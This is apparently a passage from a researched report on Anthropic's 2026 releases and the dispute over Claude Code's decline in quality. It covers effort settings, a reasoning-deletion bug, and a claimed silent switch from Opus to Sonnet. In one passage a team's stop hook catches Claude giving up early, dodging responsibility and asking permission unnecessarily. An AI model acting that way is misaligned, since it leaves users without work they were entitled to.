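The release closest to a finished app came on 24 November. Anthropic's *Turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps* (2026) describes an "Install as app" option that gives an artifact its own icon and window. The installed app can use Claude and the user's connectors, which are links to services such as a calendar or e-mail account. It updates automatically when somebody edits the artifact. Anthropic employees had used the option to make an image editor with layers, a file manager and a small performance monitor.

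An installed app starts with the same powers as a web page. The user can then let it send notifications or respond to keyboard shortcuts. The highest level, full computer access, lets it run programs and read, change or delete files without asking each time. Claude asks for permission again after every update, because a new version might do something different. But if part of the app comes from another website, that part can change without Claude asking again.

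The secretary could use this to sort race photos on their own computer, which the builder in the screenshots was apparently not meant to do. It would be less useful for the album, because members would have to install it through the Claude app on a Mac or Windows computer, and phone users would have only the ordinary artifact.

Federico Viticci, a technology writer, tested the installed apps and called them "an app creation playground that only requires basic prompts". He noted that Anthropic had bypassed both Apple's App Store and the security check Apple applies to programs from outside the store. Six Colors' *Claude now lets you vibe code HTML Mac “apps”* (2026) quotes him and agrees that the idea is important, but describes the current version as "full of limitations and clever hacks". The apps pass their commands back through the Claude app, so unlike a published website, they depend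 on it.

### Claude Ship

On 23 November, one day before the installable artifacts, Anthropic released Claude Ship. It is for teams that want to check changes to an existing program, although its name recalls "Let's ship something great".

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes three parts. Code Review looks for faults in a pull request. PR Steward repairs failed tests and conflicts with other changes, and explains how to undo what it did. Claude Approvals then uses the team's written rules to decide whether the change may go ahead without a person. Claude Ship doesn't create an app from a prompt, and it provides no database, sign-in or hosting. Programmers often say "ship" to mean "release", which is enough to explain the shared word.

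### The features compared

By December 2026 Anthropic's announcements covered the early stages of the builder well and the later stages poorly.

| Feature in the screenshots | Closest release | What was still different |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and templates | Artifacts, with examples to customise | Very little |
| Live preview | Artifacts and Claude Design | Very little for apps that run in the browser |
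| Database and storage | Persistent storage in artifacts | No database for the owner to manage |
| Sign-in and users | Claude accounts | No accounts that belong to the app |
| Secrets | Connectors to outside services | No store for the app's own keys |
| Security scan | Code Review | Works on pull requests, not on a beginner's project |
| Logs and visitor analytics | No close match | Both missing |
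| Publish | Links to artifacts; Netlify for designs | No hosting by Anthropic for a full-stack app |

Geeky Gadgets had written that the builder would remove the need for outside security, sign-in and deployment services. With the products Anthropic released, users still needed outside services for much of this. The secretary could start the album in Claude and end up with a working site, but Lovable or Netlify would run it.

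### Whether the builder was real

Searches on 6 December 2026 found no launch or cancellation of the builder, and no confirmation from Anthropic that it had existed. The product menu on Anthropic's website in late November listed artifacts, Claude Design and Claude Ship, but no app builder.

PiunikaWeb thought the screenshots were too detailed to be just an early idea, but detail is weak evidence because Claude or Lovable could have produced a convincing picture of a settings panel within minutes. According to PiunikaWeb, @hysteresis_x, who posted the screenshots, had also described a new Claude Code window for several repositories, and Anthropic released a redesigned desktop app much like it on 14 April. This is better evidence, because a person who had seen one unreleased Anthropic product could well have seen another. But TestingCatalog had described the new window by 13 April, so @hysteresis_x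 may not have needed inside access to know about it.

This and AprilNEA's earlier claim about a hosting service make it more likely than not that the images came from a real test version, though the images can't show how much of that version worked.

If the builder was real, it is unlikely that Anthropic turned it into Claude Design, which came out in the same month as the screenshots and must have been nearly finished by then. Claude Design also had a different purpose and few of the pictured settings. Anthropic may have dropped the builder, or may still have been working on it in December. It had a commercial reason to wait, since Lovable was paying for Claude's models and selling through Anthropic's marketplace, while Lovable and Netlify kept customers' apps online.

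## What was claimed about Opus 4.6

The app-builder screenshots named Opus 4.6 as the model in use, which isn't evidence of how well it worked. In the same weeks, developers complained that Opus 4.6 had become less accurate and reasoned less. Some readers of the leaked source also said that after three server errors in a row, Claude Code switched users from Opus to Sonnet, a smaller and cheaper model, without telling them.

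Geeky Gadgets repeated two guesses about the cause of the decline, an unannounced update and a shift of resources to the coming Opus 4.7. It wrote on 14 April that Anthropic had not yet addressed the complaints, but Cherny had already answered them on X. gu-log (2026), a blog, summarised his reply on 9 April as saying that all subscribers got the same Opus 4.6 and that the difference was in the effort level, which sets how much work the model does on a request. Anthropic had lowered the default level in March and restored it on 7 April.

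Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a widespread belief among users that Anthropic had "nerfed" Claude, or deliberately weakened it, either to save money or to free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it had adjusted the default effort setting but denied any link to computing limits or to Mythos.

### How results can get worse with the same model

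Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a rounding error in a shop's payment code. The fix can get worse for several reasons even if the model's weights don't change.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting controls how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks and how far it goes before asking the developer. At low effort, Claude might fix a rounding error in a price without opening the file that calculates refunds, which has the same error.

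The system prompt also matters, because if Anthropic adds an instruction to write less, Claude may skip the short explanations in which it works out its next step. If the program stops sending Claude's earlier reasoning back to the model, Claude may, for example, change a shared function that it had decided an hour earlier to leave alone.

Heavy load mostly causes delays and errors and does not directly make a finished answer worse. But it can trigger a fallback to another model, which may be less capable, and it gives the company a reason to choose cheaper settings.

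Each of these causes would leave different evidence.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Lower effort | The same task goes well again after the developer raises the level |
| Altered system prompt | An older version of Claude Code, or a direct request without its prompt, does better |
| Lost context | Long sessions go wrong while fresh ones work |
| Fallback | The model name returned with some answers is not the one the developer chose |
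| Heavy load | Delays and errors cluster at busy hours, but finished answers are as good as before |
| A changed model | Direct requests with fixed settings also do worse on a fixed set of tasks |

Few users could run such tests, partly because a model gives different answers to the same request. If Claude solves 70% of a set of tasks and a change lowers this to 67%, a tester who compares separate samples needs roughly 3,800 attempts before the change and 3,800 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A developer who notices three bad answers in an afternoon has little evidence that the model has changed. Axios also mentions that people get used to a tool that once impressed them and start to notice its mistakes.

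Asking Claude doesn't help much either, because it has no information about Anthropic's settings beyond what is in its prompt or on the web. When the analyst Patrick Moorhead asked, Claude answered that Anthropic had reduced thinking "across all surfaces including claude.ai" but that talk of secret nerfing went too far. The first part of that answer conflicts with Anthropic's later account, which limits the changes to Claude Code and two related products.

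### Measurements from one team's logs

The most detailed evidence of a decline came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD. In early April she opened an issue in Anthropic's repository titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". Claude Code saves a record of each session on the user's machine, so she could compare its behaviour over time.

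According to openclaweco's *Claude Code's Performance Degrades Significantly*, her sample covered four projects from late January to early April. It contained 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of the model's thinking, 234,760 tool calls and more than 18,000 user prompts. She reported that thinking depth had fallen by 67%.

Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that Claude went from reading code an average of 6.6 times before an edit to 2 times, a drop of 70%. Claude also rewrote whole files more often instead of changing a few lines. The team had a stop hook, a script that runs when Claude is about to finish, to catch it dodging responsibility, giving up early or asking for permission unnecessarily. The script caught nothing before 8 March and about ten cases a day from then to the end of the month.

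These numbers are much better evidence than an impression because they have dates, they cover thousands of sessions, and other developers can count the same things in their own files. They are also consistent with each other, since a model on lower effort would both think less and read less.

The figures still don't isolate the effect of Opus 4.6. Anthropic released that model in February, so the January sessions presumably ran on an older one, and the comparison is partly between two models. The team's work was also unusual. According to VibeCodeHQ, Laurenzo and her collaborator Ben Vanik ran more than 50 agent sessions at once on compilers and graphics drivers, and had merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend before the trouble started. A team that moves from exploring a codebase to finishing its changes will see fewer reads per edit even if the model stays the same. The count of zero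 before 8 March is informative only if the script was already running and looking for the same phrases.

VibeCodeHQ adds that Laurenzo had Opus 4.6 analyse the logs. A script can check a count of file reads, but any judgement about the quality of the reasoning came from the model whose performance was in question. All these figures measure behaviour, not the share of tasks that Claude completed correctly before and after.

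Two security companies published figures that measured results more directly. Dave Kennedy, the chief executive of TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan (2026) repeats the figure in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* but doesn't give the sample size or explain how TrustedSec combined the three measures, so the figure is hard to interpret.

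Nolan also cites Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1, 50% for Sonnet 4.5 and about 30% for OpenAI's models. She uses these figures as evidence of the spring decline, but the rates for the Claude models are nearly the same, and she doesn't list Opus 4.6. The figures support a complaint about the security of Claude's code in general.

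### The switch from Opus to Sonnet

The fallback claim spread through *Claude Code Source Leak*, the post that gave the leak's size as 163,000 lines. The post warned that people who paid for Opus "may unknowingly receive Sonnet responses during high-load periods", and included a few lines of code that switched the model from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4 after three errors in a row.

Longer analyses of the source confirm that a fallback existed but describe a much narrower one. *Chapter 6b*, part of an online book about Claude Code, reproduces the passage. It concerns error 529, which Anthropic's servers send when they lack capacity for everybody. (An individual user who reaches a limit gets error 429.) The program works through these steps:

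1. It checks that the error is a 529.
2. It counts the error only if the user is on a standard Opus model and has not signed in with a Claude subscription. An environment variable, a setting on the user's machine, can extend the count to everyone.
3. At the third counted error in a row, it checks whether the session has a fallback model.
4. If there is one, it discards the unfinished answer and sends the request to that model.

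claude-code-inspect's *Error Handling* supplies the other branch: without a fallback model, outside users get an error message. *第 20 篇:API 调用与错误恢复* (2026), a Chinese analysis, gives the same conditions and names the excluded subscribers as those on the Pro and Max plans. It also notes a programmer's comment that the check for Opus may be left over from a time when Claude Code always used that model.

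None of the three reproduces the lines in the post. The real code has no fixed switch from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4, because it falls back to whatever model the session specifies. The post's version is probably a paraphrase that left out the conditions.

When the server was overloaded, only a developer who paid by use, chose Opus and had a fallback model would have moved to Sonnet, unless somebody had set the environment variable. A developer who paid by use and had set no fallback got an error at the third attempt. A Max subscriber stayed on Opus, and Claude Code retried up to ten times, with waits that doubled from half a second to 32 seconds, before giving up after about two and a half to three minutes. The code therefore cannot explain a general decline among subscribers, who made many of the complaints.

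It is less clear whether the switch was silent. *Chapter 6b* shows that the program logged each switch for Anthropic, with the names of both models, but neither it nor claude-code-inspect establishes whether the user saw a notice.

By May 2026, Anthropic's *Error reference* stated that Claude Code "does not silently change model versions". It also lists cases in which Claude Code can fall back to another model, such as when a user reaches their Opus quota or a cloud region lacks the chosen model. A subscriber who paid for Opus could therefore end up on another model after reaching the quota, though not for the reason given in the post. The `/model` command shows which model is active.

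Later versions gave users more control. In August, Anthropic added hooks that let developers block a switch, require confirmation or attach a note to it. Its documentation from November describes a message prompting users to change to Sonnet themselves when Opus is under heavy load. Anthropic also introduced a different automatic switch for Opus 5, which applies when a safety filter flags a message. It is on by default, but users can turn it off so that the conversation pauses instead.

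### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code, the office agent Cowork and a toolkit for building agents.

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 |
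| A system prompt that limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 |

Anthropic lowered the default effort level because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. When users complained, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on the default. The company now says the change was the wrong tradeoff.

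Accounts differ on whether Anthropic announced the change. gu-log dates it to 3 March and reports no announcement, changelog entry or banner. Anthropic says a dialog inside the program explained the reasons, and Axios quotes a 6 March post by Cherny on how to change the level. So there was some public notice within three days, though many users evidently missed it.

The bug came from an attempt to save time and money. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning with every request, and Anthropic's servers reuse their processed copy of the conversation. After an hour without activity, that copy has expired. Anthropic decided that Claude Code should drop the old reasoning once when a developer returned to such a session, because the servers had to reprocess the conversation anyway.

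The program instead dropped Claude's older reasoning on every later request. A developer returning to the payment code after a long lunch would have found Claude still working, but able to see only its most recent block of reasoning. If the developer sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. Claude then repeated itself, forgot why it had made an edit and chose odd tools. The constant deletions also prevented the servers from reusing their copy. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their limits unusually fast.

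Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find this bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it. It had passed human and automated code reviews. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty change and provided the necessary repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic made the third change because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. It instructed the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

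The guess about Opus 4.7 has a small element of truth, because Anthropic did make Opus 4.6 slightly worse while tuning Claude Code for its successor. But that began two days after Geeky Gadgets published the guess, and it involved a line of text, not a transfer of computing power.

Anthropic denied the larger accusation, writing that it never intentionally degrades its models and that neither its API, through which developers send requests directly to a model, nor the systems that run the models had been affected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, likewise wrote that the complaints had real causes, but in the harness rather than the models.

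Anthropic also promised to test every change to the system prompt more widely, to introduce risky changes gradually and to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code. InfoQ (2026) lists the staff's different builds, which the leaked source had already shown, among the reasons Anthropic missed the faults. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on the day of the post.

### How well the explanation fits

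InfoQ concludes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report closely match Anthropic's account, although it does not verify every claim. The dates partly support this. Her stop hook began to catch problems on 8 March, four days after the effort change. The bug could have added to these problems from 26 March, but the length limit came after her data ended.

But in her title she blamed updates in February, before any of the three changes. If Claude's thinking had already decreased by then, Anthropic's account doesn't explain why, though the switch from an older model to Opus 4.6 might.

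The lower default may also not have applied to Laurenzo's team. According to gu-log, only Pro and Max subscribers got it, while enterprise and pay-per-use customers stayed on high. openclaweco describes her team as connected directly to Anthropic. If that means the team paid by use, and gu-log is right about the default, the 4 March change did not affect her and something else caused the problems from 8 March. LongPort reports that other users saw no improvement after they raised the effort themselves. The bug could explain that, but only from 26 March.

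The timing of the April commentary is also odd. Anthropic had fixed the first two problems by 10 April and did not introduce the third until 16 April, so none of them should have affected an up-to-date copy of Claude Code when the claims about "the Anthropic leaks" spread on 12–14 April. Some users may still have had an older version, and Cherny had explained that a chosen effort level carries over to later sessions. Commentators may also have been repeating complaints from March. It is possible that Anthropic missed a cause, but nothing published so far points to a particular one.

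Critics mostly attacked Anthropic's conduct and motives. Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that the explanation was constructive but had come about seven weeks after the first change. Kennedy welcomed the explanation but called the delay "crummy". Muratcan Koylan of Sully.ai accused the Claude Code team of "gaslighting" people who had raised concerns. According to Nolan, Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and later defended some of the changes as benefiting users.

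The other dispute is about computing power. Anthropic had suffered outages, and it had limited use at peak hours and restricted access to Mythos. The revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor, claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", but maintained that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes.

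Both statements can be true. Medium effort uses less computing power, and Anthropic wrote that it also helped users stay within their limits. An outsider can't tell from the change whether the company wanted faster answers, lower costs or both. The bug is harder to explain as a way to save capacity, because it made the servers process the same text repeatedly. The evidence supports the users who said Claude Code had got worse, but gives little support to the claim that Anthropic had secretly weakened Opus 4.6.

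### Model names in the code and later releases

Readers also searched the leaked source for future models and disagreed about what Capybara meant. *Inside Claude Code* also lists an unreleased model called Numbat. People claimed that the code named Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8 too, but that article mentions neither.

| Name | What Anthropic had released by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Released on 16 April |
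| Sonnet 4.8 | No release found |
| Numbat | No model under this name |

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 about two weeks after the leak, with a new effort level, "xhigh", which became the model's default in Claude Code. The name was easy to predict because 4.7 is the next number after 4.6. A version number in code may also be just an example or a placeholder.

At the end of May, the newest Sonnet was still 4.6, although Anthropic had just released Opus 4.8. By August, Anthropic had moved to a new number series, and Claude Code was using Opus 5. Anthropic may have planned a Sonnet 4.8 and then renamed or dropped it, or it may never have planned one.

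Numbat can't be checked in the same way, because Anthropic does not sell models under their internal codenames. Numbat could be any model the company released after March, or one it abandoned.
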